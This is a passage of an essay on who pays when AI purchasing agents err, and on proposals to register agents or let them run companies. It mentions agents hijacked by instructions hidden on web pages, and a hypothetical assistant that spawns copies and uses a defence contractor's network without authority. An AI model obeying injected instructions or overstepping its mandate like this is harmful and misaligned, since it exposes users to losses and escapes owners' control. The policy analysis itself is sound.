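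Nobody has settled whether an AI agent counts as the person who received the card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes both regulations, had issued no guidance on agents when Chargeflow checked in November. In the example, though, the user probably pays either way, because they either made the payment using the agent as a tool or gave the provider that made it access to the card. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

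This treats the provider like a helpful relative, which isn't very convincing. People choose relatives they trust and can ask them for the money back, whereas a provider is a company that may have advertised a spending limit as a reason to use its product. Still, the commentary is fairly clear, and a bank that relied on it would have a good chance of winning.

The user has a much stronger claim if a criminal hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page, and uses it to buy a ticket in someone else's name. The criminal had no authority to make the purchase, and the user received nothing. A hijacking and an agent's mistake could both look like a $480 payment to an airline, so the bank has to find out why the agent bought the ticket.

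Businesses usually have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers wire transfers and commercial payment orders, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). A company whose agent wires a supplier $48,000 instead of $20,000 would therefore have to ask the supplier to return the extra $28,000.

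### Visa's rule on agents

Card networks also have their own rules for disputes. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can reverse it through the network. This is called a chargeback, and the merchant can fight it with evidence that the sale was valid.

Visa added rules for agents in April 2026. They are in section 4.1.23 of the 24 October edition, and Chargeflow summarizes that section. Before an agent platform stores a card or acts on instructions, it must verify the cardholder's identity and get their consent, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set. The platform must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a platform.

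Section 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action the agent's platform takes. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes Visa's wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

The agent ignored the cardholder's limit when it bought the $480 ticket, so the platform seems to have broken Visa's requirement to follow the cardholder's criteria. Under these rules, the cardholder is still responsible for the result. The section does not create a procedure for recovering the money from the platform, and the cardholder would get nothing if Visa disqualified the platform.

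Visa's rule cannot take away rights that Regulations E and Z give consumers. It is more likely to affect chargebacks, where a merchant could cite it against a customer who blames the agent. In the spring, Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so merchants and banks had to work out who pays for an agent's mistake from Mastercard's general rules on stored cards and disputes.

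Goodwin expects the merchant, not the bank, to bear the loss in practice. That could easily happen if the bank accepts the user's story and the airline has no record of what the user told the agent. According to TinyFish, the networks' public dispute guides have no category for an agent's mistake and no place to record the agent's mandate. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that systems that can show which instruction an agent followed will be more likely to win disputes.

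The law probably leaves the user with the loss, and a chargeback might move it to the airline. It is a little perverse that neither makes the company whose software overspent pay anything.

An agent that pays with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, may leave the user with no dispute process. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase system that lets an agent pay a website instantly. x402 has no chargebacks, so the user would have to persuade the seller, such as an airline, to send the money back.

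### Britain asks how to change its rules

UK law treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. If the customer didn't consent, the bank must normally refund the payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Suppose an AI agent makes a £480 payment. If the customer and the bank agreed only that the agent could use the card, the bank can argue that the customer consented to the full £480. If they agreed that the agent could spend up to £200, the payment looks unauthorised.

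On 14 July 2026, HM Treasury asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating (question 15 of its consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*). In the same paper, the Treasury acknowledges that the current regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by 16 November, according to Chargeflow.

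The government wants Britain to lead the world in payments by agents, so it may be reluctant to impose heavy liability on the companies that build them. But another plan in the consultation could help users more directly. The Treasury would give payment companies a new legal right to set up variable recurring payments, in which a customer approves a series of future payments from a bank account and can cap each payment and the total for a period. If an agent paid this way under a £200 cap, the bank would refuse a £480 ticket.

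### What the provider owes

The provider is the most obvious company to blame, but its contract with the user may limit its liability. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use disclaimers to manage their responsibility for purchases, and notes that a disclaimer making the user responsible for everything might be too unfair to enforce. A US user could also sue for negligence, but many states restrict such claims when the only harm is lost money. If the provider advertised its spending limit as a firm cap, the user might do better to claim that the advertisement was deceptive.

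A British user who pays for an agent has a clearer claim. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and a contract cannot exclude that duty. The contract can sometimes limit compensation to the price of the service, if the limit is fair. For an agent that costs £10 a month, the user might then recover very little.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It could therefore help someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs, but not someone whose agent bought an expensive ticket by mistake.

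A user with a good claim must still show how much they lost. If they don't fly and can't change the ticket, the loss is $480. If they do fly, and the agent could have booked a similar flight for $200, the loss is $280. If every flight that day cost at least $450, an obedient agent would have bought nothing, and a user who takes the trip anyway will struggle to prove they lost much.

### Who could stop the mistake most cheaply?

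Lawyers and economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1960s. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

| Who pays | How they could prevent the $480 ticket | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Check every booking before payment | Takes time, and people stop reading |
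| Provider | Compare the total with the limit before releasing the card | Does not catch a bad flight within the limit |
| Seller | Allow free cancellation for several days | Cannot see the limit, and other customers would use the offer when they change their minds |
| Bank or card network | Decline any payment above $200 | Someone has to pass on the limit |

Suppose a provider's agents book a million flights a year, and one booking in 500 exceeds the user's limit by $280. The 2,000 mistakes cost $560,000. The provider could check each price against the limit with a few lines of ordinary code that run outside the AI model, so the model cannot override the limit. If this check costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, it costs far less than the mistakes it would prevent.

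Users could also prevent mistakes by spending half a minute checking each booking. That adds up to about 8,300 hours, worth roughly $167,000 at $20 an hour. They would still miss some mistakes and would lose much of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

These figures are invented, but the provider would remain the cheapest choice under most reasonable assumptions, because it builds the check once for all users. A bank could do nearly as well if it received the user's limit with the payment. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can reject a purchase above that limit before it reaches the bank. The payment token used by Stripe and OpenAI helps less. It works only for one merchant and one total, but if the agent has put a $480 ticket in the basket, a token for $480 will pay for it.

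The answer is different when the agent makes a poor choice within its limits. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* gives an example from Goodwin's lawyers in which an agent books the right route, under budget, from an approved seller. The ticket is useless because it leaves the passenger only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags. A simple price check wouldn't catch this. The provider could add a rule about connections, but it can't foresee every way a flight might be unsuitable, and a traveller who reads the itinerary might spot the problem in seconds.

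The provider should probably pay when its agent breaks a clear limit, even if the provider was not careless. This rule, known as strict liability, suits such cases because the mistake is easy to define and the provider holds the records. For a bad choice within the limits, the provider should pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Otherwise users would have little reason to give clear instructions, and providers would have to compensate them for any purchase that disappointed them.

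The seller should pay when it caused the mistake, by displaying a false price or ignoring a limit it had received. The bank could refund the user first and recover the money from the provider, as banks already do with merchants. That would suit users, who know how to dispute a card payment but are unlikely to sue a software company over $280.

Strict liability works only if the provider can pay. Providers could buy insurance, and if one flight in 500 costs them $280, the expected cost is 56 cents a booking. An insurer can also charge careless providers more. But software mistakes don't occur at a steady rate. If a faulty update makes 10,000 agents each overspend by $280 in one morning, the claims come to $2.8 million. If several providers rent the same faulty model, an insurer that covers them all receives those claims together. Insurers might respond by setting low caps on payouts or excluding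 shared models.

Still, liability rules deal with a fault shared by many agents better than most of the trading rules do. No individual user would hire a lawyer to recover $280, but a provider that owes users their combined losses of $2.8 million has a strong reason to test the next update.

These rules do nothing about harm from agents that work properly. Suppose a storm cancels the evening's last flight from an airport, and another airline has 60 seats left, 20 each at $190, $300 and $480. Sixty stranded passengers have told their agents to get them home for up to $500. The agents buy every seat within a minute, and the last 20 passengers pay $480. Their agents have obeyed instructions, so nobody owes the passengers anything. If each agent searched 50 times before buying, and the airline's software treated the 3,000 searches as a sign of demand, it might raise the fares further. The passengers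 would then have driven up their own fares, but nobody would have made a mistake that these rules cover.

### Is it too early for new laws?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame and said that audit trails show what happened. In April he had told senators that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026). Chris Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said earlier in the year that it had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rules, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

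Lawmakers could reasonably wait. Agents have made few purchases so far, and most still ask the user before buying. Card networks may also decide to protect users voluntarily, as they did when they waived cardholders' $50 liability for stolen cards. A detailed law written now could require safeguards that are out of date within a year.

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, sounded more concerned in a speech a few days after Ferguson's remarks. He said that agents authorized to shop and pay on their own could make more unintended purchases and would need stronger safeguards (Daly, 2026, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*). Payment systems now check that a buyer is entitled to pay, but they will also have to check that an agent may pay for that buyer. Waller asked who is liable when an agent makes an incorrect purchase, and said banks may need to adjust fraud detection designed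 around human habits (webindia123, 2026, *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales*).

Waller also expects businesses to make good use of such agents, because their purchases often repeat and already follow rules about budgets and approved suppliers. Those rules would make an overspend easier to detect. But business purchases are larger, and the law gives businesses fewer rights to a refund.

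The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher want regulators to act before the largest platforms settle how agents work. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, they propose standard labels that disclose which sources an agent consults and which sellers it favours, and they want outside auditors to check the labels. They would also let users move their preferences to a rival agent and turn off automation for purchases with personal or political meaning. To keep the new rules from becoming outdated, they would have them expire unless lawmakers renew them.

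These proposals would help people choose a better agent, but they wouldn't determine who pays for the flight. In March the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, made a narrower request. According to Chargeflow, it asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. The think tank worried that rules written for people would slow the adoption of agents, so both technology companies and consumer groups might support the change.

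Ferguson is right that existing law gives an answer in most cases. But for a debit or credit card, that law probably makes the user pay for the provider's mistake, and a perfect audit trail would only prove that the agent exceeded its instructions. The CFPB could change this without a new law, by revising its commentary so that the rule about relatives and co-workers does not apply when a company's agent breaks a recorded spending limit. The bank would then have to refund the $480 and would need a way to recover it from the provider, which Visa's rules do not yet offer.

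## Proposals to register AI agents and give them legal identity

A bank that refunds a customer for an agent's $480 ticket can recover the money only if it knows which company runs the agent, and the customer can usually tell it. An airline, an exchange or a stranger who suffers a loss may know only that some software placed an order, and the software may be gone by the time they complain. Scholars and governments have therefore proposed agent identifiers, which are records attached to an agent that show what it is and who is responsible for it. They have also proposed agent registries, which are lists an agent must appear on before it can trade or buy. Some would also let agents run companies.

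### What counts as one agent?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the decision to use the network traces back to a copy of the assistant that nobody admits to running.

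The number of agents depends on what counts as an agent. Suppose a provider runs one model for 10,000 customers, each with a purchasing agent, and every agent starts five helpers to search different shops. There is then one model, 10,000 purchasing agents and 60,000 running copies, including the helpers. If a shop allows each agent two concert tickets, a customer could get two tickets if the shop counts only the purchasing agent, or twelve if it also counts the helpers.

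Agents also change over time. An agent may run for a fraction of a second, or for years while its owner replaces its model, instructions and stored memory one by one. If the owner copies an agent that broke a contract, it is unclear whether the copy inherits the bad record.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identification, which sorts the software into units that each pursue a consistent set of goals. The aim of thick identification is for a penalty to affect the unit that caused the harm. They compare the problem to a pair of twins. If Anna takes the blame whenever her twin Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does.

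Most proposals would establish only thin identification, which is enough to decide who pays for the $480 ticket. Arbel and colleagues think it will be inadequate as agents work for longer with less supervision, because owners can't prevent actions they can't foresee.

### Somebody to sue

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that markets have always depended on registration. Ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. A modern company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, but AI agents have no equivalent registration.

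Hadfield and Koh describe two possible remedies. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company responsible for everything it does. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and an agent told to "go make $1 million" could do many things that nobody foresaw. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, with assets of its own that a court can seize.

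Proposals to register AI agents also raise the question of how long a register should keep an agent's past breaches. A permanent record could exclude an agent for a fault its owner fixed years ago. A record that owners can erase or falsify is worse, since nobody can rely on it. An owner could in effect erase a record by deleting the agent and starting an identical one.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how a public register of AI agents could work. Each entry would name whoever is accountable for the agent and give an address for legal papers, as company registers do. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. The government could effectively shut down an agent by revoking its registration, because the agent would quickly lose its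 economic value.

Finance already has a version of this rule for companies. Since 2018, EU investment firms have generally had to refuse trades from a company without a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code in a global register. Companies obtained codes because their brokers would otherwise have refused their trades. The rule would be harder to enforce for AI agents, because a company has to open an account before it can trade, while an agent can use an account that a person opened.

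*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed a more detailed identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one user's session. It would give the other party information about the system behind the instance. The companies that run AI systems would issue the identifiers, and much of the demand would come from businesses that deal with agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from Chan's group, proposed further tools outside the agent itself, including certificates about its behaviour, channels for reporting incidents and ways to reverse its actions. The owner of the $480 ticket would benefit more from a way to undo the purchase than from knowing which instance made it.

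Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a proposal from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An owner would register an agent with an independent registry and receive a code that works like a licence plate. A shop could see the code but not the owner's name, which the registry would disclose when necessary. The registry could also hold a profile listing the agent's models, test results, owner and spending authority. Checking would be optional, so a shop could ignore the code for a $5 purchase and ask for the full profile before a $50,000 one. The scheme would need no new law, but it would do little about businesses that prefer not to check.

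### Companies run by software

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identifiable people would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The agent in charge could use it to issue passes to other agents, such as one that allows purchases up to $100. The law would treat any action taken with a valid pass as the company's own, so nobody would have to work out which copy of which model acted. A public registry would hold the owner's identity and the information needed to check passes. It could also publish limits on each agent's authority.

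If an airline's computer had to check a register that listed a user's $200 limit, an order for a $480 ticket would fail before anyone paid.

The argument about thick identification is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and an A-corp would hold both. The agent in charge would therefore have reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would waste their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to fines and lawsuits.

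The *Institutional AI* experiment offers some evidence for the last step, since published penalties sharply reduced collusion between simulated sellers. But those sellers had simple, stable goals. Weeding out badly run A-corps by letting them fail could also be expensive for others, because a company that fails after causing harm may have no money left to compensate its victims.

Arbel and colleagues expect the benefits of A-corps to attract some users. They give four reasons why voluntary adoption would still fall short:

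- someone harmed by an agent they never dealt with had no chance to insist on a registered one;
- agents can present false credentials;
- some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymous agents;
- honest businesses may skip the check because it costs money and could lose them sales.

The first reason matters most for trading, because an investor who loses money in a crash caused by other people's agents never chose to deal with them. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act publicly to do so through A-corps, and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability. They also suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance.

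In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) hopes to avoid making registration compulsory. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, standard registration would add legal protections, and full registration would also require a surety bond, which is money set aside to cover claims. The register would use blockchain technology and give insurers the information they need to price risk. The scheme could attract careful owners, but owners who expect to cause harm have the least reason to post a bond.

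### Delaware and Argentina

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, may test AI-run companies first. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner. The owner would be liable for the company's debts only if the owner gave it too little capital or used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the other side of each deal that it was part of a test. The programme would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

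Under the draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a state committee would decide who may take part in the programme. Applicants would have to prove that they and the new company have enough capital, describe the risks to others, explain how they would wind down the test, and swear that they can shut off the agent. They could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though each agency could refuse to waive its own. Companies outside the programme could still use agents but would not get the new legal form.

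The sponsors have their own interests in the bill. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would chair the committee. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the work with industry. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez expects a new type of company to add to that revenue. The legislature will not consider the bill until 2027.

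Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent a bill on AI-run companies to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void that would let AI act with impunity. However, the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). On that point, the bill protects victims better than Delaware's draft does.

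### Registers that carry legal limits

A register could also hold the rules an agent must follow. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. In their scheme, an independent registry links each AI system to an identified person or company and to legal documents that software can read. A program checks each act against those documents, including any relevant legislation, as the agent carries it out. Revoking the documents removes the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues advise organisations to admit only registered agents.

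Blycha and colleagues' scheme works best for precise rules, such as a limit of €80 or a ban on trading a particular share, which a program can easily enforce. A program would have difficulty enforcing MiFID II's rule against contributing to a disorderly market, because applying it requires judgment and depends on what everyone else is doing. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme in practice, and they list participants outside it as one of its limitations.

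Some controls need more than one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can act. A broker that runs all its own agents can monitor or stop them. Firms that share a marketplace need common rules and someone to enforce them. On the open internet, no central authority can see all the agents, and failures can involve whole populations of them. A register could supply common names for agents there, but someone would still have to collect the data and look for patterns.

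| Proposal | What goes on the list | Who runs it | What the owner must provide | Agents not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Agents | Government | An accountable party and an address | Businesses would have to refuse them |
| Chan and colleagues | Running instances | Companies that run AI systems | Information about the system | Businesses decide |
| August workshop | Agents, under codes | Independent registries | Identity, and a profile for some uses | Businesses decide |
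| Arbel and colleagues | A-corps | State or national government | Ownership and digital keys | Eventually barred from acting publicly |
| Werbach | Agents, in three tiers | A decentralized blockchain registry | More at each tier, up to a bond | No added legal protection |
| Delaware's draft | AI-run companies | State committee | Capital, a test plan and an off switch | No new legal form |
| Blycha and colleagues | AI systems and data | Independent registry | A responsible party and machine-readable limits | Organisations advised to refuse them |

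### How a shop checks a signature

Some private registries already exist. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It builds on Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web traffic that the internet company Cloudflare helped develop. Mastercard registers agents for its Agent Pay programme.

Each agent provider has a secret key for making signatures and a matching public key for checking them. When an agent visits a shop, the check works as follows:

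1. The agent's software signs details of the request, such as the shop's address, the time and a number used only once.
2. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, looks up the provider's public key in a directory.
3. It uses the public key to confirm that the matching secret key signed those exact details.
4. It rejects the request if the signature has expired or the number has appeared before, since someone may have copied an old request.

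Visa's version also marks whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop can therefore let recognized agents compare prices while blocking unknown software. The same check would have let Amazon identify Comet and block it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the provider's secret key signed the request, not that the agent followed its mandate, that the user wanted the product, or that the provider will pay for a mistake. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks the agent, its next request will still carry a valid signature. A provider may also use one key for all its customers, so the signature alone may not distinguish one customer's agent from another's.

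Private registries also have limited legal reach. Hadfield points out that they can govern relations among their members and the parties to a transaction, but not the rights of outsiders. For example, a card network can remove a provider from its directory but can't order the provider to compensate an outsider.

Website names could support another private registry. Dyson's *A critical and timely question* describes a bid by a group called ACF to run addresses ending in ".agent" and set rules for whoever uses them. Such a registry could help people recognize reputable agents, but an agent can buy goods without having its own website.

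### Governments start with technical standards

Governments have so far done more on technical standards for agent identity than on registers. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a plan to adapt existing login and permission systems to agents. The plan concentrates on agents that organisations use internally, which are easier to identify than unknown agents arriving at a shop or an exchange because the organisation already knows who owns the software.

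Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations give agents distinct identities and keep people accountable for them. The framework is voluntary and does not create a public register. China requires registration of certain algorithms and chatbots, but not of each agent that shops for a customer.

### A thousand agents with one owner

Suppose one person uses 1,000 trading agents to buy shares in a company that has 100 million shares. Each agent buys 6,000 shares, so together they own 6% of the company. US law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% to disclose the stake, and shares under common control are counted together. If the owner hides the connection between the agents, they can keep buying while other investors don't know that someone is building a large stake.

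If the owner spreads the agents evenly over ten brokers, each broker sees purchases of only 0.6% of the company. The SEC could eventually connect the accounts from trading records, but a good register would make this much faster.

The proposals differ in how easily they would expose the owner. A web signature might show only that all 1,000 agents came from a popular provider with many other customers. The workshop's codes would hide the common owner from brokers by design, although a registry could reveal it. But if the owner split the agents evenly among five registries, each registry would show a stake of 1.2%, so the registries would need to share data or let regulators search all of them together.

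An A-corp would work well if all the agents traded through one company. If the owner set up 1,000 A-corps, the ownership records would still connect them, provided the named owner was the real one. Legal entity identifiers are weaker because, although they record the parents of many companies, a company that belongs to an individual doesn't have to name that person. Blycha and colleagues' checks could miss the scheme too, because 6,000 shares might be well within each agent's limit. The program would need a rule about the owner's total and a running count across all the agents.

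Investigators can use a register to identify accounts with the same owner and examine them together. Common ownership does not prove wrongdoing, because a fund may have good reasons to run many agents, and 1,000 agents with one owner might trade against each other by accident.

Suppose the 1,000 agents belong to 1,000 strangers and all run on the same model. If they buy or sell together, a register of owners correctly shows 1,000 unrelated people but not the model their agents share. Unlike the US and Indian schemes for trading algorithms, the workshop's profile lists the underlying model. That would help regulators only if owners had to keep their profiles current and the registries had to share them.

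### Privacy, cost and evasion

A register that records every purchase could reveal a person's illnesses, politics and finances. The workshop proposes collecting little data, storing sensitive details with a neutral third party, and releasing them only through a legal process. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card, which a shop can accept without learning everything about the cardholder. But they also want ownership of A-corps to be public. If a shop can look up the owner from the A-corp's number, the credential gives little privacy. Registers could allow searches only by courts and regulators, but this would make it harder for victims to investigate for themselves.

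People who don't use agents may also lose some privacy, because shops that treat agents differently may ask everyone else to prove they are human.

Registration could also favour large firms. If a register charged $10 a year for each running copy, the provider with 60,000 copies would owe $600,000. It would owe $100,000 if the fee were charged per customer and $10 if it were charged per provider. A small start-up would find it harder than a large firm to post a bond or provide the capital that Delaware would require. Registering the responsible party and letting software issue temporary passes to copies would keep the cost down. The behavioural certificates proposed for pricing agents would cost much more, because someone has to run the tests.

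Evasion is harder to prevent. An owner can register under someone else's name, run an open-source model at home, or have an agent pose as a person. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also worry that strict rules on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies. They suggest training models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions without explicit human instructions, but an owner who wants to evade the rules can give those instructions.

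The best reply is that a register doesn't need to catch every agent, because most useful agents eventually need a bank, broker, large shop or cloud provider, and those businesses can check registrations. Checks by brokers would cover much of the stock market but would do less about agents trading on decentralized crypto exchanges, where victims also have the least chance of recovering money.

### Who benefits from limited liability?

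Legal personhood raises a different objection, that it could help an owner escape responsibility. Suppose an owner creates 1,000 AI-run companies with $2,000 each. Half use borrowed money to bet that a share will rise, and half bet that it will fall. When the price moves, 500 companies gain $10,000 each and the other 500 lose the same amount.

| | One company makes all the bets | 1,000 separate companies |
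|---|---|---|
| Gains | $5 million | $5 million |
| Losses the owner bears | $5 million | $1 million |
| Losses the lenders bear | None | $4 million |
| Owner's net profit | None | $4 million |

The owner makes $4 million without predicting anything. Owners of ordinary companies can try the same thing, but agents would make it much easier to run 1,000 companies. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp, and the inconvenience of running so many, would discourage owners from creating them in large numbers. That is probably true of an ordinary business, but in this example, registering 1,000 companies at $500 each would take only $500,000 of the $4 million.

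Their better reply is that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or exists to hide fraud. Lenders can also ask for more collateral. But a stranger harmed by market manipulation can't negotiate in advance, and may have to sue the owner as well as the company. Delaware's capital requirement would help, but the committee would have to decide how much capital is enough for an agent that can do almost anything a company can.

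Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu doubt that accountability requires personhood, because existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for their agents. The case for registration is stronger, because a register can name a responsible owner without limiting what that owner has to pay. Limited liability might encourage useful experiments, as it does for other businesses, but lawmakers should justify it on those grounds, not as a concession needed to identify an agent's owner.
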